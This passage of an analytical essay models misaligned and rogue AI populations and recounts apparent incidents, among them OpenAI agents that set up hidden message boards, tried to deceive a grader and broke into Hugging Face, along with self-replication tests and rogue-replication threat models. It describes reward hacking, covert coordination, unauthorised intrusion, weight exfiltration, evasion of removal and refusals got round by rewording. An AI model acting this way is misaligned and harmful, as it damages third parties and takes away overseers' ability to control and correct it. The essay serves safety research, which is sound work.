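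These measures work against rogue AIs, which have no legitimate owner. A misaligned AI that hides its goals and works for a respectable company can use the company's chips, electricity and lawyers, so the law does much less to slow its growth and may protect it.

### A test of growth

Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by measuring growth directly. They could train two versions of the same model, one to be aligned and the other to pursue a hidden goal by any means. Each version would start with the same money and compute in a controlled economy, where it could earn, trade and buy more compute. The difference between their growth rates would be the misaligned version's growth advantage.

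El and Zou's experiment contains part of this design, since it compares versions of the same model before the same audience. It lacks a version trained equally hard to win but penalised for misleading anyone. If that version won as often as the unrestricted one, honesty would not be a disadvantage in that market.

Researchers would need to run the contest with and without human approval of major decisions, and with and without enforced property laws. They should also vary each side's starting share, because under increasing returns the aligned version might win if it starts with 60% and lose if it starts with 40%. They would have to create the misalignment themselves, because a model whose misalignment was unknown might behave well just for the test.

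The contest would have to be large enough to detect a small growth advantage, such as 0.01 a month. If the monthly difference in growth typically varied by 0.1 from one comparison to the next, telling that advantage from zero would take about 400 independent monthly comparisons, or 34 pairs of AIs that each ran for a year.

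## Is the misaligned share a fixed number?

The share-growth equation has two inputs, a starting share and a growth advantage. The example treats the starting share as a known count, 10,000 misaligned agents in a million. But many of the million would be copies of a few models, and copies tend to fail together. So "1% misaligned" could mean that one agent in a hundred is misaligned, or that there is a 1% chance that all of them are.

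### Same average, different risk

If each of the million agents has an independent 1% chance of being misaligned, the number of misaligned agents will almost certainly fall between 9,700 and 10,300. If the agents are instead all copies of one model, which has a 1% chance of being misaligned, there is a 99% chance that none of them are misaligned and a 1% chance that all million are. The expected number is 10,000 in both cases.

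If safety depends on an aligned majority, independent agents are much safer than identical ones, because about 99% of them will be aligned. With identical agents, there is a 1% chance that all of them are misaligned, including the members of Christiano's 99 groups, which would leave no aligned agents to protect anyone. If one attacker is enough to make the world unsafe, identical agents are safer, because they probably include no potential attackers, whereas a population of independent agents is sure to contain thousands.

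Real populations lie in between. The table divides the million agents equally among several models, each with an independent 1% chance of being misaligned.

| Number of models | Chance that any agents are misaligned | Chance that most agents are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 10% | about 1 in 5 billion |
| 100 | 63% | practically zero |

Variety among models protects against a misaligned majority but makes it more likely that some agents are misaligned. It protects much less if different models can fail for the same reason. For example, if a flaw in a training method that every developer uses creates a 0.1% chance that all models are misaligned, the chance of a misaligned majority is at least 0.1%, however many models there are.

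Even a weak tendency to fail together matters in a large population. Let p be the average misaligned share, n the number of agents, and ρ the correlation between any two agents' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The standard deviation of the share, or how far it typically strays from its average, is

√(p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n))

For a million agents and an average misaligned share of 1%, the standard deviation of the number of misaligned agents is about 100 if the correlation between agents, ρ, is 0, but about 10,000 if ρ is only 0.01. Adding more agents hardly reduces the second figure as a share of the population.

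Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, in which about a tenth of AIs end up on humanity's side, also depends on there being many independent chances for AIs to be aligned. If all the AIs ran on only five models, each with an independent one in ten chance of being aligned, there would be a 59% chance that none of the AIs was aligned.

The share can also change whenever companies replace their models. If everyone used the same model and switched to a new one every three months, and each model had an independent 1% chance of being misaligned, the chance of at least one misaligned model within ten years would be 33%. The share would be 100% for the three months each misaligned model was in use and zero the rest of the time.

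### How alike will AIs be?

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that aligned and misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist at the same time. Training a powerful model costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies. Competitors will probably imitate a method that has worked instead of risking a new one. Hubinger therefore expected all advanced AIs to be about equally aligned or misaligned.

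Hubinger also expected misaligned models to go wrong in similar ways, because a given training process tends to produce the same simplified substitutes for what people wanted. A million agents with the same wrong goal could act together instead of competing with one another, as they would if their goals were unrelated.

Critics replied that similar methods can still produce different models. Other developers will train their own models from scratch once they see it can be done. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, can also make copies of one model differ almost as much as separate models do, and a careless company could fine-tune an aligned model into a misaligned one.

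Recent tests give each side some support. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating on hacking tasks in all five leading models it tested. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which AIs went beyond a test and carried out unauthorised hacking. Models from different developers evidently share this failing but differ greatly in how often they show it.

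### Why a test result is not a share

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as a percentage of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

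None of these figures is the share of agents that are misaligned. All copies of GPT-6.2 Astra have the same weights, so 0.8% cannot mean that one copy in 125 is prone to cheating and the rest are not. The average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happened in. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. If a company gave 100,000 copies a task like that one scenario, about 20,000 would cheat.

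Cheating is also a broad category. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. That is bad behaviour but weak evidence of a lasting goal that would make an agent fight for resources. But some cheating also goes unnoticed, so AISI treats the rates an AI monitor found in its own tests as lower bounds.

The same weights can behave well in one setting and badly in another. OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into computer systems during a hacking test when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Wu and colleagues showed that exposure to another agent's unsafe work can make a model behave less safely. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's results, attempted unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulated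 hacking tests more often than two older OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks.

"1% misaligned" could also mean that every agent misbehaves in 1% of situations. On an ordinary day, a survey of the million agents might find 10,000 misbehaving. If a software failure put half the agents in a situation where they misbehave, the number would jump to 500,000, although no agent's weights had changed.

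### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how quickly the misaligned share can change. It began in May with tasks that agents could not complete. In a training run, one agent needed a scientific file it could not access. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI's agents shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They did not have to break in, because OpenAI had given them access to install packages.

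OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool. It believes that some of them generalised from this and improvised their own channels, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. During one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the attack, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

By early July, agents had taken control of Artifactory and overloaded it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret code. The set includes 198 tasks (22%) that no model has solved, some of which are impossible. But 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among these 198.

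Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in the rebuilt store and asked them for help by creating a folder whose name was the message. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

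Within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret code for any task. But they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any code they had not obtained through the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to deceive this grader, with a few coordinators assigning the work. METR understands that OpenAI never ran such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated codes.

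About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face as part of this effort, looking for private data that might reveal how the grader worked. They used login details left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run their own programs on its servers and copy private data and code. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

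METR used an AI tool to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining, based on their written reasoning during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications in detail.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
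| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents were trying to pass a test, and many were also trying to help their peers. They do not seem to have sought power or money. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some doubted that it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part, and another stopped a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered that manipulative. In about 1,300 records, METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

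About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The copies also came up with the same ideas independently. Another group of agents had set up a message board about five hours before the main one, whose founder apparently didn't know about it, and two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. This is an example of correlated failure, although most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the board. Many of them had the same weights as the participants, but their tasks and time limits were different.

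On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model broke into OpenAI's own systems. That model had received different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. This is evidence against the idea that separate fine-tuning is enough to make failures independent. But it is only one case, and the two break-ins were not independent, because these agents used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

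METR does not know why a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded these questions. Wu and colleagues ask how agents come to gather on the same board, and suggest hidden channels, shared inputs or independent discovery. The records suggest that the first users of the main board found it independently, since agents that tried to cheat through the shared store could see the messages there.

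The investigation had a problem with correlated failure. The records were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. Shared blind spots weaken the argument that a majority of aligned AIs could catch the others. In the earlier example of a fifty-step plan, the plan's chance of going unnoticed would rise from 8% to 95% if whatever hid the first step also hid the other 49.

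### What an observer would have measured the day before

On 7 July, no agents were attacking Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, 533 agents had already been active on the message board for at least four hours, and about a fifth of them, roughly 100, were involved in the attack, mostly in preparations. If OpenAI was running 20,000 agents in total, that was 0.5%. Later that day, over 90% of the 533 had joined. The eventual 700 participants were 3.5% of the same assumed total.

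The observer could therefore have reported 0%, 0.5%, 3.5% or 90%, depending on when they looked and which agents they counted. The 90% comes closest to measuring how readily agents would join once they had a reason and an invitation. But it overstates the risk for an average agent, because the 533 agents were already helping one another to cheat. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board if they had a hard task and a large budget for reasoning, so a survey of agents with easy tasks and short time limits would have missed most of the danger.

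The agents' earlier behaviour would have been a better guide than any count of attackers. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May and, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, decided not to stop the work or tell senior staff. On 27 June, security staff linked suspicious network activity to the hacking tests and to an improvised message board, but let the tests continue. OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning much more widely, and says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

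### Measuring how failures coincide

To find out whether the misaligned share is stable, researchers would have to measure how often agents fail together. They could test copies of one model by running the same scenarios many times. Suppose the model cheats in 20% of all runs. It might cheat in a fifth of the runs of every scenario, in which case a large group of copies would contain a fairly steady share of cheats. Or it might cheat every time in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest. Nearly all the copies given one of those scenarios would then cheat at once.

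The same method works across models and developers. If two models each cheat in 10% of scenarios for unrelated reasons, both should cheat in about 1% of them. If both cheat in the same 8%, they share most of their weaknesses. Gray Swan has put 20 models through the same 25 scenarios, so it could calculate the overlap from its existing results. It would need many more scenarios for the best models, because two models that each cheat in 0.8% of scenarios would both cheat by chance in only about one scenario in 15,600. In 1,000 scenarios, both would be expected to cheat in about eight if they always cheated together, and probably in none if they were independent.

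Researchers could test the dispute over fine-tuning by training a known flaw into one model, having several companies fine-tune copies for different purposes, and counting how many copies still had the flaw. They would also need to vary the setting by giving some agents impossible tasks, long time limits and messages from other agents. They should test both small and large groups of agents, in case there is a threshold like Crawley and Tanaka's.

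A hidden goal is harder to measure, because if a model behaves well whenever someone tests it, every copy will too. To study this, researchers could plant a secret goal in a model and ask separate teams to find it by different methods. If the teams that failed all missed it for the same reason, adding more teams would provide little extra protection.

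## How fast could escaped AIs multiply, and how fast could they be removed?

On the growth view, rogue AIs are dangerous if they add copies faster than they lose them. Several experiments have measured how well AIs can copy themselves, but there is very little evidence on how fast anyone could remove the copies.

### METR's threat model

In November 2024, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which described how an escaped AI could multiply into a large population. Someone releases or steals a model's weights, or the AI copies them out itself. The escaped agents earn money, rent or buy chips with it, and run more copies. They spread across many hidden groups of computers so that the authorities cannot shut them all down. A large enough population could do serious harm.

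METR estimated that AIs with 5% of the market for email scams that trick companies into sending payments would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The AIs could probably use shell companies to pass basic identity checks when buying chips. They could also buy gaming chips, which METR thought made up about a tenth of the capacity for running AI models. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication, but its researchers disagreed about how large a rogue population would become.

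Income roughly limits how many copies rogue AIs can run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for the two H100 chips that run a mid-sized open model at $5–8 an hour, or about $44,000–70,000 a year. Rogue AIs that earned $200 million a year and spent it all on rent could run about 2,900 to 4,600 copies. Each copy could run several agents at once, for a possible total of tens of thousands. To grow beyond that, they would need other income or stolen computing power.

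AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety rules, while models have become much better at it. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI now treats replication as a research topic that no longer delays a release, and Anthropic has dropped it from the abilities that trigger its stronger safeguards.

### Tests of separate skills

The AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench in 2025 to test the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 sets of tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of these sets. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

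On RepliBench, the models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. RepliBench scores these skills separately, but an escaped AI would need all of them in sequence. If it had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four only 13% of the time. The tasks are also simpler than their real equivalents, and they do not require the AI to stay hidden throughout.

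### Copying without an instruction

The ability to replicate matters less if AIs never try. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 agents that were not told to copy themselves. In one of two settings, an agent ran a busy online service and had to keep its response time below 50 milliseconds, which it could do by starting more copies of itself on the company's computers. The researchers counted how often each agent started more copies than the task required.

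More than half of the agents showed a marked tendency to start more copies of themselves than they needed. An older Qwen model did this in all ten trials, starting an average of 6.6 copies per trial, while Claude Sonnet 4 started exactly two each time, never more than it needed. When the researchers forbade the agents to use more of the company's computing power, OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20% of trials, down from 90%, but another Qwen model still copied itself in 90%.

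These agents had permission to manage the computers, and the copies stayed where the owner could delete them. An agent that started seven copies when two were enough may have misjudged the capacity it needed, not tried to spread. The study shows that agents can make unneeded copies without wanting to escape, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI would leave its owner's computers.

AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the time of its trends report. But AIs can make such attempts under special conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. An AI may also seek more computing power for reasons other than survival. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR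 report* points out that companies train AIs to be very aggressive about solving hard problems, or appearing to solve them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face for this kind of reason.

### From one machine to the next

Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence of breaking in and copying. They told an agent to attack a particular server, install a model there with the software it needed, and start it. The agent had to work out by itself what the server's weakness was and how to make the copy. They counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered requests. The success rates below exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

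| Model | Attempts that produced a working copy | Runs the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 19% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate therefore doesn't measure how fast Claude could multiply, because the model it installed would be Qwen, which succeeds much less often.

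The Qwen models copied themselves, and some of the copies made further copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts in the first generation, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. Each generation faced a different weakness, so the decline does not prove that copies get worse. The model also refused in 78% of third-generation runs. Refusals offer little lasting protection, though, because rewording the request often got past them and anyone can train them out of an open model.

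In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India after a single instruction at the start. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If the population kept doubling at that pace, one copy would become more than 100 million in a day, but it would run out of suitable machines long before reaching that number.

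The experiment supplied those machines. Each target had an easy weakness, no defences such as intrusion detection, and chips large enough to run the model, and the agent knew its address. Few servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding such servers that an AI could break into.

### Breaking into a better-defended network

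AIs have since become much better at breaking into computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended company network simulated by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took it over in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

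GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would still be far above what models managed in April. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

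The test had no security team trying to stop the attack. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The models didn't have to install copies of themselves, keep those copies running or repeat the attack from a new machine. The result shows that a strong network may not keep such an AI out, but not how long the AI could stay.

Other tests found clearer limits. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. METR's *June 2026 progress report* found that agents inside AI companies could complete weeks of engineering work when progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at stealth, strategy and predicting what an opponent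 would do. An escaped AI would need all three skills to survive a search.

### Copying speed against removal speed

Whether a rogue population grows depends on how many new copies each copy makes before someone removes it. This number is the reproduction number R from the contagion view, applied to copies instead of behaviour. It equals the time a copy survives divided by the average time it takes to add another working copy.

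| Average time to add a working copy | R if copies survive 1 day | R if copies survive 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | 240 |
| 17 hours | 1.4 | 14 |
| 10 days | 0.1 | 1 |
| 30 days | 0.03 | 0.3 |

If each attempt took an hour and 6% succeeded, as in the third generation of Air and colleagues' experiment, an AI would need about 17 hours to copy itself. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, and conclude that AIs could copy themselves faster than people could find the copies. That is true if targets are plentiful, because each copy would make about 14 more before it was detected (an R of 14). But if a copy needed a month to find each suitable machine, R would be 0.3 and the population would shrink, even if detection still took 10 days.

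Ten days may also be the wrong figure for a rogue AI. A human intruder can steal documents while the server keeps running normally, but a large model takes over expensive chips that someone else wants to use. Copying the model also involves large file transfers and a new program that uses the chips heavily. But such activity is routine at AI companies, which own many of the suitable machines. The agents in the experiment also varied how they copied and set up the model, so a defender who looked for one fixed pattern would miss some of them.

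### Chips and accounts

Large models are easier to contain than small ones because they need more hardware. The largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, so they don't fit in the 640 gigabytes of chip memory on a server with eight H100s unless they are compressed. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single chip and could soon run on good consumer hardware. Limits on chips would therefore work best against the most capable AIs, at least until smaller models catch up. AISI's trends report put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, but AISI warns that its later measurements of hacking ability do not show whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

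Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments could use this concentration to track chips and bring them into monitored centres. But he thinks it is far easier to stop people from training a dangerous model than to stop the model from running afterwards. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run the trained model, so governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips.

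The number of chips outside the monitored centres matters, even if they are a tiny share of the total. If governments monitored 99% of 10 million suitable chips, the remaining 100,000 could still run 50,000 copies of a model that needs two chips per copy. Smuggled chips and military data centres would be particularly hard to monitor, because smugglers keep no records and governments may refuse inspections.

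Cloud providers can check who is renting their chips, block suspicious payments and limit how much a new customer may buy. These checks would slow an AI that has to pay for its hardware, but not one that breaks into a legitimate customer's account. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found models relatively good at obtaining computing power, at least in simplified tests. Stronger checks could include meeting customers in person or visiting their businesses, though small providers might lose sales by insisting on this.

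A company that deploys agents can limit them from the start, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests capping their number and total spending. An agent that can start at most ten copies and spend $100 cannot build a large population inside the company, however badly it behaves. The caps no longer apply once an agent runs on someone else's computers, and nobody then has the authority to shut down copies everywhere.

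### Can anyone remove them all?

An AI that can move between cloud providers is harder to remove than one that depends on a single company. Suppose it keeps one copy at each of three providers, and each provider has an independent 50% chance of finding and deleting the copy it hosts in a given week. The chance that all three are deleted in the same week is 12.5%. If at least one survives, it can replace any that were lost.

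But these extra copies would become a weakness if providers cooperated. If finding any one copy allowed all three providers to remove theirs, the AI would lose every copy 87.5% of the time. Providers would need to recognise related copies and act quickly on one another's warnings, including across borders.

Open models are also harder to remove because anyone who has the files can start again. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from its own machine. Removing the public files would block that route but not affect the copies people had already downloaded. Barnett thinks releasing autonomous AI models is almost impossible to reverse.

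*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once AIs can replicate reliably. That does not follow, because removal can keep a population small without eliminating it. Suppose that each week defenders remove half of all rogue copies, while replication adds 30% of the number present at the start of the week. A population of 10,000 would fall by a fifth each week, to about 1,100 after ten weeks. If people also launched 100 new copies every week, the population would level off at 500. That would be a success on the view that safety depends on growth, but not on the view that one attacker is enough.

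Removal would also select for copies that are better at hiding, so defenders could not count on a 50% removal rate for long. A copy that uses its chips lightly, rarely moves and avoids crime is harder to find, but it also earns less and spreads more slowly. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* sketches a fictional plot in which a very capable escaped AI lies low to avoid a drastic response, such as a worldwide shutdown of AI chips. If a real AI did the same, its slow growth would be poor evidence that it was weak.

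### A scenario with a million rogue AIs

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), a fictional scenario written as an alternative to *AI 2027*, gives figures for a large escape. In mid-2026, a developer releases an open model that can replicate over the internet. Some people run it carelessly, and others send it out on purpose, often with money to get started. About 100,000 copies are active by November 2026 and about a million by April 2027, so the population doubles roughly every six weeks.

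Of the first 100,000 rogue AIs in the scenario, 70% try to earn money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare, 7% have various other goals and 3% want to cause destruction. Many of those earning money still send it to the people who launched them. All of them count as rogue because nobody can control them, but some are doing what their owners intended and so are not misaligned.

Governments respond by tracking computing power, requiring identity checks and, in many countries, making it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI. They cannot shut down most data centres because the economy depends on them. They go after the most harmful AIs first, which keeps the destructive share at about 3%. That share never reaches zero because some of the other AIs turn destructive. Some cloud providers resist the checks because rogue AIs are good customers, and one sells a stolen model instead of reporting it.

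In the scenario, growth slows at a "saturation" level, where hardware and other bottlenecks make further copies difficult. Its author says the models would be too large for the population to exceed a few million. Money could set a lower limit. If each copy needed two rented H100 chips, a million copies would cost $44–70 billion a year, more than 200 times the $200 million from fraud in the earlier example. To get past that limit, rogue AIs would have to run several agents on each copy, steal most of their computing power or earn far more from ordinary work.

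November 2026 has passed without any public report of a rogue population on this scale, so the scenario's date was probably too early. We can't infer a removal rate from this, because people may not have had to remove many rogue AIs yet.

### Measuring the removal rate

Researchers know roughly how long a copy takes to make and how often an attempt succeeds against an easy target. They do not know how many suitable machines an escaped AI could find, how much money each copy could earn, or how often an attempt would succeed against active defenders. The largest gap is the removal rate, because no one has a good estimate of how long a copy would survive once people were looking for it. EleutherAI recommends estimating the "reproduction numbers" of uncooperative AI behaviour, including autonomous replication, but that requires knowing what happens to copies after they start running.

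Cloud providers could measure part of this now. With the owners' permission, they could place harmless programs on 200 machines, make each one look like an unauthorised copy of a model, and record when someone shut it down. The people responsible for finding the programs should not know about the test. If half the programs were still running after ten days, the true share that survives that long would probably be between 43% and 57%. Providers could also examine how long they have taken to remove programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency, which also use stolen computing power.

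A harmless program cannot hide or move, so researchers would also need to test real agents in a sealed network. The network should contain several simulated cloud providers, machines with and without suitable chips, and defenders with the tools that companies normally use. Researchers would release a few copies and count how many new copies appeared and how many the defenders removed each day. The test would have to run for several generations, because a copy that can answer requests may still fail to copy itself.

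*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test with a small part of this design, in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of an agent's services. A full test would replace that process with defenders who learn from each attempt, and would vary the number of defenders and whether the providers share warnings. It would also need to be repeated with each new generation of models, because the success rate of Claude Opus models in Air and colleagues' experiment rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.
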